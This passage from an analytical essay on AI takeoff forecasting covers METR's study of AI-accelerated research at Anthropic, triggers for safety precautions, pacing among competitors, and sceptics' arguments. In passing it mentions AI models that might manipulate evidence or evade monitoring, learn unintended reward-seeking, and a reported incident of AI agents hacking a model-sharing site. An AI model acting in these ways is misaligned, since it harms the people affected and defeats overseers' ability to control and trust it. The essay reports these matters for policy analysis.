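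The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods rely heavily on data from one company over about a year. The first three methods also extend a trend without allowing for automation to speed it up further, so their dates could be too late as well as too early.

The February date relies on the few model runs that match an event that seems to have happened, though the model gave it less than a 4% chance. Such runs tend to have extreme settings, which then determine what they predict next. If the true explanation is something the model leaves out, these runs may give the wrong date even though they fit the observation. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had failed but could not reach a strong conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later.

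Selecting runs this way also treats METR's figure as correct. Suppose a rival model of faster takeoff had given a 40% chance of such a speed-up, against 4% for the original. If the speed-up were certain to have happened, it would favour the rival by 10 to 1. Now suppose that METR would report a speed-up of this size 70% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. The chance of the report is then 34% under the rival model and 12.4% under the original, a likelihood ratio of 2.7. Someone who had given the rival a 20% probability should raise it to about 41%, not 71%. The error rates are invented, but any chance of a false report would weaken the evidence, and even a moderate chance weakens it a lot when the speed-up was unlikely under the original model.

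There is still a good case for shortening the forecasts. A group that had studied the question for years put a low probability on what METR found, and its previous estimates had mostly relied on indirect measures. The report also matters for practical decisions, since METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

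### From a speed-up to a runaway

Cotra warns that if Anthropic's acceleration compounds, extending the trend implies superintelligence within a year. Staff reports give some reason to doubt that it is compounding so strongly. Staff said they were about 4 times as productive in spring and 12 times as productive in autumn, seven months later. By dprkay's reading of METR's chart, Anthropic's index was rising by around 29 points a year, or about 17 points over those seven months. Reported productivity therefore grew by about 7% per point, while Cunningham and colleagues require 15% for a runaway. Informal reports are too unreliable to settle the question, but the claim that staff are 12 times as productive doesn't by itself imply a runaway.

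Evidence for claim 3 also raises the overall probability less than its prominence suggests, because many people already believed the claim. The earlier illustrative estimates for the five claims (90%, 60%, 80%, 50% and 50%) gave a joint probability of 11%. Raising claim 3 from 80% to 95% increases that to only 13%, whereas raising claim 4 from 50% to 70% instead would increase it to 15%. The study matters more for pacing, which depends on claim 3 but doesn't require a runaway. If capabilities advance twice as fast and safeguards don't, legislators and safety researchers have half as long to prepare for any given level of AI, even if the pace never rises again.

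Another year of index scores would help show whether the acceleration is compounding. If Anthropic had a single lasting speed-up, its index should rise by about another 29 points by October 2027. If the pace nearly doubles again, it should rise by about 55. The difference equals almost two years of progress at the industry's recent rate, so it would be easy to detect, although Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. But by the time those scores were available, a compounding takeoff would be well under way.

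Companies could publish more useful measurements sooner. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how researchers spend their time, how companies divide their compute, and what share of research spending goes to capital rather than staff. Data on researchers' time would be especially informative. Kwa calculates that if Anthropic's researchers now spend only 17% of their time coding, other work is a serious bottleneck, but if they spend more than 80%, extra code can replace much of that work. Tadepalli's results suggest also tracking how quickly companies make their models cheaper to run for the same work, because this rate accounts for more of the uncertainty about an explosion than all his other inputs combined.

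## Fixing in advance what evidence triggers a precaution

Companies could publish all of these measurements and still disagree about what to do with them. An if-then commitment, which is a promise to take a particular precaution if a particular thing happens, settles part of that disagreement beforehand. Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, argued for such commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In one of his examples, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that consumers can't easily get it to do so. If that protection isn't ready, the developer has to delay.

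People who disagree about when AI will gain a dangerous ability can still agree to take a precaution once tests show it. Someone who thinks the ability is decades away expects the commitment to impose almost no burden, and someone who expects it next year gets the precaution in time. Several AI companies already have policies of this kind. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry report, these companies name worrying capabilities in advance and link test results to decisions about developing or releasing a model.

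### What makes a good trigger

A trigger has to be measurable, or people will argue about whether it has occurred instead of acting. It also has to come early enough for the precaution to be ready. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer of effective compute between the models it had tested and a dangerous level of capability. In an example from the company's current policy, effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer would last about ten months. If AI doubled the rate of progress, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year, and the same buffer would last about five months. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in 2024, saying that the science of testing couldn't yet support a precise number.

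The trigger should also be hard to manipulate, and an independent party should judge whether it has been met. A finding that it must slow down would be very expensive for Anthropic, which has $895.4 billion of compute commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Outside reviewers also catch ordinary mistakes. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report.

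Finally, the commitment has to name an action that someone will really take. This is where Anthropic's policy has changed the most. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic gave up that promise in February 2026, arguing that pausing while less careful developers continued could make the world less safe. Karnofsky, who had since joined the company, advocated the change. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

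His change of mind shows that a voluntary if-then commitment is weakest when a company would have to give up the most to keep it, though it doesn't refute the idea of such commitments. If a company can rewrite its promise shortly before the trigger occurs, the promise is more a forecast of the company's behaviour than a commitment.

### False alarms and misses

A trigger can fire when no danger is coming (a false alarm) or fail to fire when danger is coming (a miss). Lowering the trigger causes more false alarms and fewer misses, and raising it does the opposite.

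Suppose AI has either made progress 1.4 times as fast, which is harmless, or 2.4 times as fast, which is the start of a dangerous takeoff. The dangerous case has a 10% probability. Measurements of the speed-up follow a bell curve around the true value, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The last three columns show the average cost of mistakes, counting one false alarm as 1:

| Trigger fires at | False alarms, if harmless | Misses, if dangerous | Cost if a miss is as bad as a false alarm | Cost if a miss is 5 times as bad | Cost if a miss is 20 times as bad |
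|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 42% | 4% | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 2 times | 12% | 21% | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| 2.5 times | 1% | 58% | 0.07 | 0.30 | 1.17 |

Each of the three triggers is best in one of the cost columns, so the right trigger depends on the precaution attached to it. If the precaution imposes little burden, such as inviting outside evaluators, a miss is much worse than a false alarm and the trigger should be low. A more burdensome precaution, such as stopping development, needs a higher trigger. It makes sense to have several triggers, each with its own precaution, and Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that earlier thresholds with less demanding responses may be sensible.

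Better measurement reduces both kinds of mistake. If the standard deviation in this example fell from 0.5 to 0.25, a trigger at 2 would raise a false alarm in 1% of harmless cases and miss 5% of dangerous ones.

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how a low trigger can work. Anthropic hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to need stronger protections against misuse for weapons, but it added them because it could no longer rule this out and because they imposed little burden compared with the harm they might prevent.

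### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

The most developed trigger for a fast takeoff is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also consider it met if AI dramatically accelerates AI progress, which requires all of the following:

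- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI.
- The pace is also twice the fastest that Anthropic has sustained, over at least three generations of models, without such help.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

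The definition is narrower than it was before July 2026. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace because easy ideas were running out, but AI brought it back to the old pace. AI would then be doubling the rate of progress, yet the threshold would not be met. Anthropic explains that the slowdown might keep cancelling out AI's help, so there would be no runaway progress.

That is a reasonable way to define a runaway, but the timing of the change is awkward. The new wording took effect on 8 July, one week before the date that the company's next risk report covered. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticises AI companies for adjusting thresholds once they have technically crossed them. Anthropic says the threshold has proved difficult to define, which is probably true, but the explanation would be easier to trust if an outside body had to approve changes.

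### Whether Anthropic had crossed it

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models as of 15 July. The company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, an unusually strong internal model, but was not slowing development in general, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

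The private version of the report was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that the public would have learned more if this had been described as roughly two rather than less than two.

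In its review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after the date in question, which was long enough for AI time horizons to double at the pace METR had most recently estimated.

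On 2 November, Anthropic said in an amendment to the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, Cotra wrote on 6 November that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. She works at METR but hadn't worked on the investigation or seen the redacted evidence.

Four days later, Anthropic said in a second amendment that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the decision was "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the amendment, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier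 one was about a single model, while the amendment was about where the company's research is heading.

Including expectations in the definition was a good decision, because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them. Anthropic has admitted that it once failed to recognise a significant acceleration until after it occurred. But outsiders can examine scores much more easily than forecasts, and Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

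### How the baseline decides the answer

With the same current rate of progress, Anthropic can be above or below the threshold depending on the comparison:

| Comparison | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, compared with its own earlier pace | 1.9 times |
| The same analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's index, compared with the recent trend in Epoch AI's index | 2.1 times |
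| Anthropic's index, compared with an estimate of its current pace without AI | 1.6 times |

The 2.1 comes from dividing Anthropic's roughly 29 points a year by the 14 points a year of Epoch AI's index, which isn't a fair comparison. Anthropic's version of the index uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so nobody outside the company can recalculate it from public data. In *Epoch AI*, hugobowne warns that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

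The choice of baseline period matters as much as the choice of index. Epoch AI dates the industry's speed-up to April 2024, so a baseline from before then would make almost any recent pace look dramatic. The policy avoids this by requiring a comparison with Anthropic's own fastest sustained pace. But if Anthropic was unusually slow before late 2025, merely catching up with its rivals' methods could look like a doubling.

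Attribution causes a subtler problem. Let m be the overall speed-up and s the share of the increase that AI caused. Without AI, progress would run at 1 + (1 − s)(m − 1) times the old pace, so AI multiplies the current pace by:

m/(1 + (1 − s)(m − 1))

On METR's estimates, m is 1.9 and s is about 80%, so progress without AI would be 1.18 times as fast as before, and AI would multiply that by 1.6. For AI to double the pace with the same s, m would have to be about 2.7. If AI caused only half of the increase, its multiplier would stay below 2 however fast progress became.

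Taken literally, the comparison with progress without AI is much stricter than the separate requirement that AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling. Cotra's short summary of the policy includes only the comparison with past progress. On that comparison, 1.9 is so close to 2 that measurement error alone could determine whether the threshold is met. Publishing the estimate and its range would be more informative than announcing whether it has passed 2.

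### What happens once the threshold is met

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down. The company plans ambitious security research and what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to test its models' alignment systematically and to have internal testers who are better at defeating its safeguards than all its public bug-bounty participants combined. It will publish its progress in risk reports, which at least one outside party will review.

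Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are more demanding. At this level, a developer should make a strong argument that neither teams backed by the most powerful states nor malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own, and allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

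This trigger leads mainly to disclosure and better security, which are useful even if no takeoff follows, so it was sensible to declare the threshold met on the basis of forecasts. But meeting the threshold did not give society more time. In its November filing, the company was still evaluating the implications.

### Checking evidence that the public can't see

The policy's rules for outside review are fairly strong as written. Once the threshold is met, Anthropic must obtain a full review of any risk report with important redactions. Reviewers see almost everything, have no financial interest in the company, and may criticise the report and the redactions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, approves the reviewers.

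Earlier reviews had weaker terms. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers said that its feedback hadn't changed their conclusions. Still, a company with a veto can block a critical review without readers knowing it existed.

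Anthropic controlled what evidence METR could publish in the acceleration study, though not METR's conclusions. Among other things, it withheld its forecasts for future models, which are particularly important to a decision based on expectations. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other laboratories go faster. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

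McCandlish's argument deserves some weight, since publishing the methods behind an acceleration could spread it. But the argument applies only to publishing the evidence, and a lab could still show it to a government. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should see the full report and, if necessary, subpoena Anthropic to get it. The company says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to its internal risk teams'. Several evaluators who reached the same conclusion separately would be more convincing than one, even if none of them could publish the data.

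### Limits on training compute

Laws mostly use a simpler trigger, the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including later reinforcement learning, and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

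Compute is easy to measure, and a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so this trigger can come very early. Companies would also struggle to hide a large training run, which needs thousands of expensive chips. But compute measures only an input. Judged by compute alone, most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models would fall below California's limit, and Kaplan writes that some of them advanced the frontier. Anthropic still has duties under the law if it has trained any model above the limit, but the limit no longer reliably identifies the models that lawmakers wanted to cover.

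A fixed limit becomes less accurate over time, with more misses and more false alarms. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in the example from Anthropic's policy. A model that needs 10^26 operations to train today would need about 3 × 10^25 next year, and would fall below even the European limit in just over two years. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would let more companies train inefficient, harmless models above the limit. Regulators such as the European Commission can revise the number, but they need information about algorithmic progress that companies usually keep secret.

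Compute is therefore a good trigger for asking questions about a model but a poor basis for deciding that it is dangerous. Both laws mainly require testing and reporting, so misclassifying a model does fairly little harm.

### Limits on pretraining loss

Pretraining loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, which is why Pachocki proposed using it in common limits for AI companies. Researchers can also measure it before reinforcement learning turns the base model into a finished product.

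Kaplan has three objections to relying on loss. One is its blind spot for reinforcement learning, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives figures from his article that show how badly a limit could fail as a result:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

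A rule against losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher than it. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their losses were almost the same.

His second objection is that developers could game the limit by changing how they train the model or format the test. Each company currently measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the losses fall but not the losses themselves. A common limit would need a shared test text, which companies would have to keep out of their training data. Independent testers could reduce this problem by keeping the text secret, but they would need access to unreleased base models.

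Kaplan also worries that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced. A model rewarded for its results can learn to get rewards in ways its developers didn't intend. This objection applies to using loss alone, but Pachocki's proposal already includes other measurements. Anthropic wants to combine measures of general capability, models' ability to evade monitoring and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others. A company would find it harder to game several measures at once, but the companies would need to agree beforehand what happens when the measures disagree.

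### Lists of dangerous abilities

Basing the trigger on what a model can do seems more direct. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Because the threshold is defined by the danger itself, a company can't avoid it just by training more efficiently.

However, it is hard to know when a model has such an ability. Fixed tests can miss new dangers or trigger precautions too early, so in 2024 Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to show that its models are sufficiently far from each threshold. This becomes difficult to show as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releasing models partly by showing that the risk is below some upper bound. Tests can't provide that bound once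 a model passes all of them. The post suggests using unsolved problems, but a model that fails to solve a famous mathematical problem might still be able to help with a weapon.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would respond to AI abilities far more drastically, by outlawing superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. The magazine *Reason* objected that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

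Precursors are meant to appear before the danger, so some systems that have them will be harmless. That is acceptable if precursors only trigger closer inspection, but a ban would prohibit the harmless systems too. Supporters can reply that a ban on superintelligence alone would come too late, because a system might be impossible to control by the time a court could recognise it as superintelligent. A better compromise would be to have precursors trigger inspection and a temporary halt, with a ban only if the developer couldn't show that the system was safe. In November Casar called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. This is closer to the mechanism of a fast takeoff, but legislators would still have to distinguish such AI from the help AI already gives programmers.

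### Pacing among competitors

Amodei has called for AI companies to jointly slow frontier AI development, and several of his competitors support at least part of the idea. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, published a joint statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". Its signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

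But none of this commits a company to slow down unilaterally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will host embedded evaluators even if no other company does, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. He also takes its core business plan to be using AI to build better AI, with the warning that Anthropic would otherwise lose to its rivals.

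Anthropic's policy includes two conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to make a strong argument that the risk is contained. This promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own measures match theirs. Neither promise applies to a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is probably where pacing would matter most.

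Whether such conditional promises can work depends on how much a company gains by racing while others pace. Suppose a company gets 10 if everyone paces, 4 if everyone races and nothing if it paces alone. If racing alone is worth 7, the company should pace when it thinks its rival is at least 57% likely to pace too. Shared measurements and outside inspectors could provide that confidence. But if racing alone is worth 12, racing is always better for each company, even though everyone would be better off if all of them paced. Only a penalty for racing would then help, and companies can't easily impose one on each other.

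Competition law makes agreements harder still, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. They can both be right, because a company can test its own models without consulting its rivals but can't set a common limit on the pace of development without them. If each company adopted limits individually, as Pachocki suggested, the legal risk would be lower than with a formal agreement, but each company would also be freer to withdraw.

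If a law required pacing, companies wouldn't need to agree among themselves. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting the compute that each company uses to make AI more capable. The company could use the rest for narrowly defined safety work and for serving customers. They would rather restrict some harmless work than let companies relabel capabilities research as something else. More of a company's work would count towards the limit if inspectors couldn't apply these distinctions reliably.

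The proposed limit would also cover the experiments that improve algorithms, unlike a limit on the size of one training run. It could still become too loose as each computing operation produced more progress, so regulators would have to tighten it using measurements from inside the companies. A national law wouldn't bind developers abroad, and a government that acted alone would face the same competitive problem as a company that did.

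## How critics can answer the evidence without claiming certainty

Any law or agreement to pace AI would need support from people who don't expect a takeoff. Some of them doubt that scaling leads to general ability (claim 2). Others doubt that faster AI research will keep leading to still faster research (claim 4), or expect society to absorb even very capable AI slowly. A single finding can seriously weaken one of these positions without affecting another, so it matters which claim a critic disputes.

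### Doubts about how far scaling reaches

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, now bases much of his case on economics. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he argues that AI companies have little room for profit because training keeps getting more expensive while competition pushes prices down. He also considers language models unreliable and says they may be improving, but perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars going into them. Three days later, in *Game over, man* (2026), he took a sharp fall in technology shares as a sign that the bubble had popped.

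A crash could weaken claim 1, because scaling needs investors who keep paying for chips. But unprofitable companies can still build better models, just as internet use kept growing after the dot-com crash of 2000. A crash would also matter less if Kaplan is right that algorithms have driven most of the recent progress. Marcus's financial argument would be relevant to takeoff if spending fell and capability growth slowed as a result, but the capability indexes showed no slowdown in November 2026.

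Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has the more fundamental objection that language models won't lead to real intelligence, though he considers them useful and good at handling sequences of symbols (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He thinks a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. His company, AMI Labs, is working on "world models", a kind of AI that he hopes will understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that he told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that current AI only replays knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development.

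That exception weakens his objection a great deal, because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software. An AI system could be very bad at folding laundry and still design a better training algorithm. METR's finding that AI models have poor judgement supports him better, since a researcher has to decide what is worth studying, but METR also found that judgement had improved in the newest models.

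LeCun could also be right about language models but wrong about takeoff. Some AI safety researchers agree with him that general intelligence needs a new kind of AI, but they expect its abilities to rise more abruptly once somebody finds it, partly because the chips to run it already exist. He also argued in Seoul that AI evolves gradually in several fields, so a superhuman AI can't suddenly appear and rule over people. That counts against a sudden jump, but a fast takeoff doesn't require one. Time horizons that double every 3.6 months rise quite smoothly but still grow tenfold in a year.

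### Doubts about how quickly society will change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity, because their owners had to reorganise production around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give society time to respond.

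Their view fits the economic evidence well so far, since AI had no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. But slow adoption elsewhere does little to slow AI research. A company that builds a better coding model can start using it the same day, without a regulator's approval. So the argument weakens the part of claim 4 about outrunning society more than it weakens claim 3. It doesn't fully answer that part of claim 4 either, because a hospital that delays buying AI can still be attacked by someone else's AI.

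In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with their opponents. Both sides accepted that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built and deployed a strong form of AGI, and that it would stop being one if that happened soon. They also agreed that transparency and auditing are useful and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Much of their remaining disagreement is about when such a system will arrive, and measurements inside AI companies could help settle that.

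### Doubts about the feedback

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that there will be a "software-only singularity", in which feedback on a fixed stock of chips produces perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the evidence didn't justify high confidence in one, and gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

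METR's study of Anthropic makes claim 3 more probable and counts against a tight compute bottleneck, so Erdil should raise his estimate somewhat. But the study doesn't show that the acceleration is compounding, and the best published estimate of the feedback is still below the level needed for a runaway. Of the sceptical positions, Erdil's has held up best through 2026 and is the least dismissive.

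In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad questions whether anyone has given good reasons to expect an intelligence explosion. One of his main arguments is that ideas get harder to find. By a well-known estimate, keeping computer chips improving at the same pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s. He adds that huge increases in computing power have tended to bring only steady gains at tasks such as chess.

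The chip example helps him less than it seems to. Over those four decades, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, or roughly five doublings of density for each doubling of effort. If AI software gave the same returns, λ/β in the takeoff models would be about 5, and progress accelerates when it is above 1. Better factories also contributed to better chips, and nobody knows whether software resembles chips in this respect. But the example does show that ideas can become much harder to find in a field whose returns would still support a runaway.

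Thorstad's case is stronger on how long such growth could last. He disputes the claim that a sustained explosion will leave AI vastly more intelligent than people, and a year of doubled progress at one company is hardly evidence for that claim. But a fast takeoff requires much less, so society could still have too little time even if he is right about the explosion.

### What a calibrated objection contains

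Critics who want to influence decisions about precautions should state which claim they doubt, how likely they think it is to be true, what they forecast instead, and what observation would change their minds. Others can then compare that probability with the threshold for a given precaution. The forecast is useful because it can turn out wrong within a year or two, long before anyone knows whether a takeoff is coming.

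LeCun's public remarks mostly lack these. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He also has "zero concerns" about recent incidents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He blames badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments in which companies test AI. He attributes much of the alarm to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and calls Amodei "deluded".

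There is a serious position underneath this, and a critic could put it like this. The numbers are invented and aren't LeCun's:

> I doubt claim 2. Language models do well at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but research also takes judgement, and I don't think they will acquire enough of it without a new kind of AI. I give a fast takeoff before 2030 a 5% chance. I expect that at the end of 2027 AI will be writing nearly all the code in AI companies while people still choose almost all the important experiments. If independent evaluators find by then that AI chooses experiments as well as senior researchers do, I will raise my estimate to 30%.

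The numbers in such a statement must be consistent. Suppose the critic thinks there is a 10% chance that evaluators will find this, and that finding it would raise the critic's estimate from 5% to 30%. The two possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to today's 5%, so the critic should drop to about 2.2% if the evaluators don't find it. A critic who expects to stay at 5% in that case has made an error, because not finding it is evidence for the sceptical view and should lower the estimate.

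This version is also easier to argue with than "zero concerns". An opponent might reply that AI could speed up research enormously while people still choose the experiments, or that 5% is already high enough to justify several precautions.

### Agreement between 20% and 50%

Patel expected a debate when he brought Erdil together with Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of *AI 2027*, in November 2026. They disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Patel puts Erdil's estimate at around 20% and Kokotajlo's above 50%. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, with a large acceleration probably following. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

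Yet they agreed that their probability estimates weren't hugely different, and that on either estimate society needs a plan it doesn't have. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be needed. On policy, they disagreed about a pause, which Erdil thinks it is too early for. They also disagreed about how well far more powerful AI would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that today's AI systems are mostly pleasant.

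The invented payoffs used earlier to compare continuing, preparing and pausing help explain why so much agreement is possible. Preparing is better than continuing at both 20% and 50%. Whether pausing is even better depends on the payoff of preparing if a takeoff comes. If that payoff is above about −129, both men should prepare, and if it is below about −214, both should pause. The gap between 20% and 50% changes the decision only if the payoff falls between those values, so the two men might learn more from testing society's defences than from arguing about timelines.

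The outcome won't settle who was the better forecaster either. Suppose we trust the two equally today, and take Erdil's estimate of an explosion before 2029 as 20% and Kokotajlo's as 50%. If none comes by then, we should move to about 62% in favour of Erdil, and if one does, to about 71% in favour of Kokotajlo. Those are small shifts for a two-year wait. Smaller forecasts resolve sooner, and Erdil offered some for 2027: AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop, and AI-controlled robots that do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in the same year.

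Past forecasts help a little. Epoch AI analysed the results of a survey on AI progress in 2025 with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, which ran it. Kokotajlo came 41st of 413 entrants, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That is a good result, although the post covers only those staff who chose to share their names. One of his worst questions was RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, on which he predicted faster progress than happened. This error is awkward because his main forecast is about the automation of AI research.

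### A trend that can't test a theory

People on both sides cite economic growth as evidence about takeoff, and an older debate shows why this often fails. Paul Christiano had argued that AI would have large economic effects before it became overwhelmingly powerful, so world output would double over four years before it doubled in one. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that this misdescribed the opposing view. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until the world ended abruptly. Much like Narayanan and Kapoor, he reasoned that new technology enters the economy slowly. He pointed out that people could already design a vaccine in a day, and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time.

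Yudkowsky would therefore expect ordinary GDP growth in 2026. Someone who expects no takeoff would expect it too, so neither Yudkowsky nor a critic can use it as evidence that the other is wrong.

AI revenue might seem a better test. Suppose that, under a theory of abrupt takeoff, AI revenue could reach anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion a year before takeoff, with each tenfold range equally likely. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue passed a rate of $100 billion a year in July 2026, which is beyond four of the six ranges. Under this theory, revenue had only a one-in-three chance of getting that far before takeoff. It was nearly certain to do so under a theory of gradual takeoff in which revenue has to pass through $100 billion. Someone who began with even odds on the two theories should now be about 75% confident in the gradual one.

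A defender of abrupt takeoff can fairly answer that those odds were never part of the theory. It concerns what happens once AI crosses some threshold of generality, not how much money weaker AI earns first. Rising house prices in San Francisco don't refute a seismologist who expects a major earthquake there. But they don't support the forecast either, and the seismologist still needs evidence about faults.

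Some of Yudkowsky's evidence is about how intelligence arises. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but nothing close to a tenth of our effect on the world, so he infers that a small change in design can bring a huge change in general ability. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, while AI developers are, which should make progress in usefulness smoother. Repeated sudden, broad gains from small changes in training would support Yudkowsky's view, while years of steady gains from large effort would support Christiano's. However, Yudkowsky also guaranteed that after any fast takeoff, people could look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed it. He may well be right, but this means that finding such precursors wouldn't count against his view.

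### Eight weeks of structured argument

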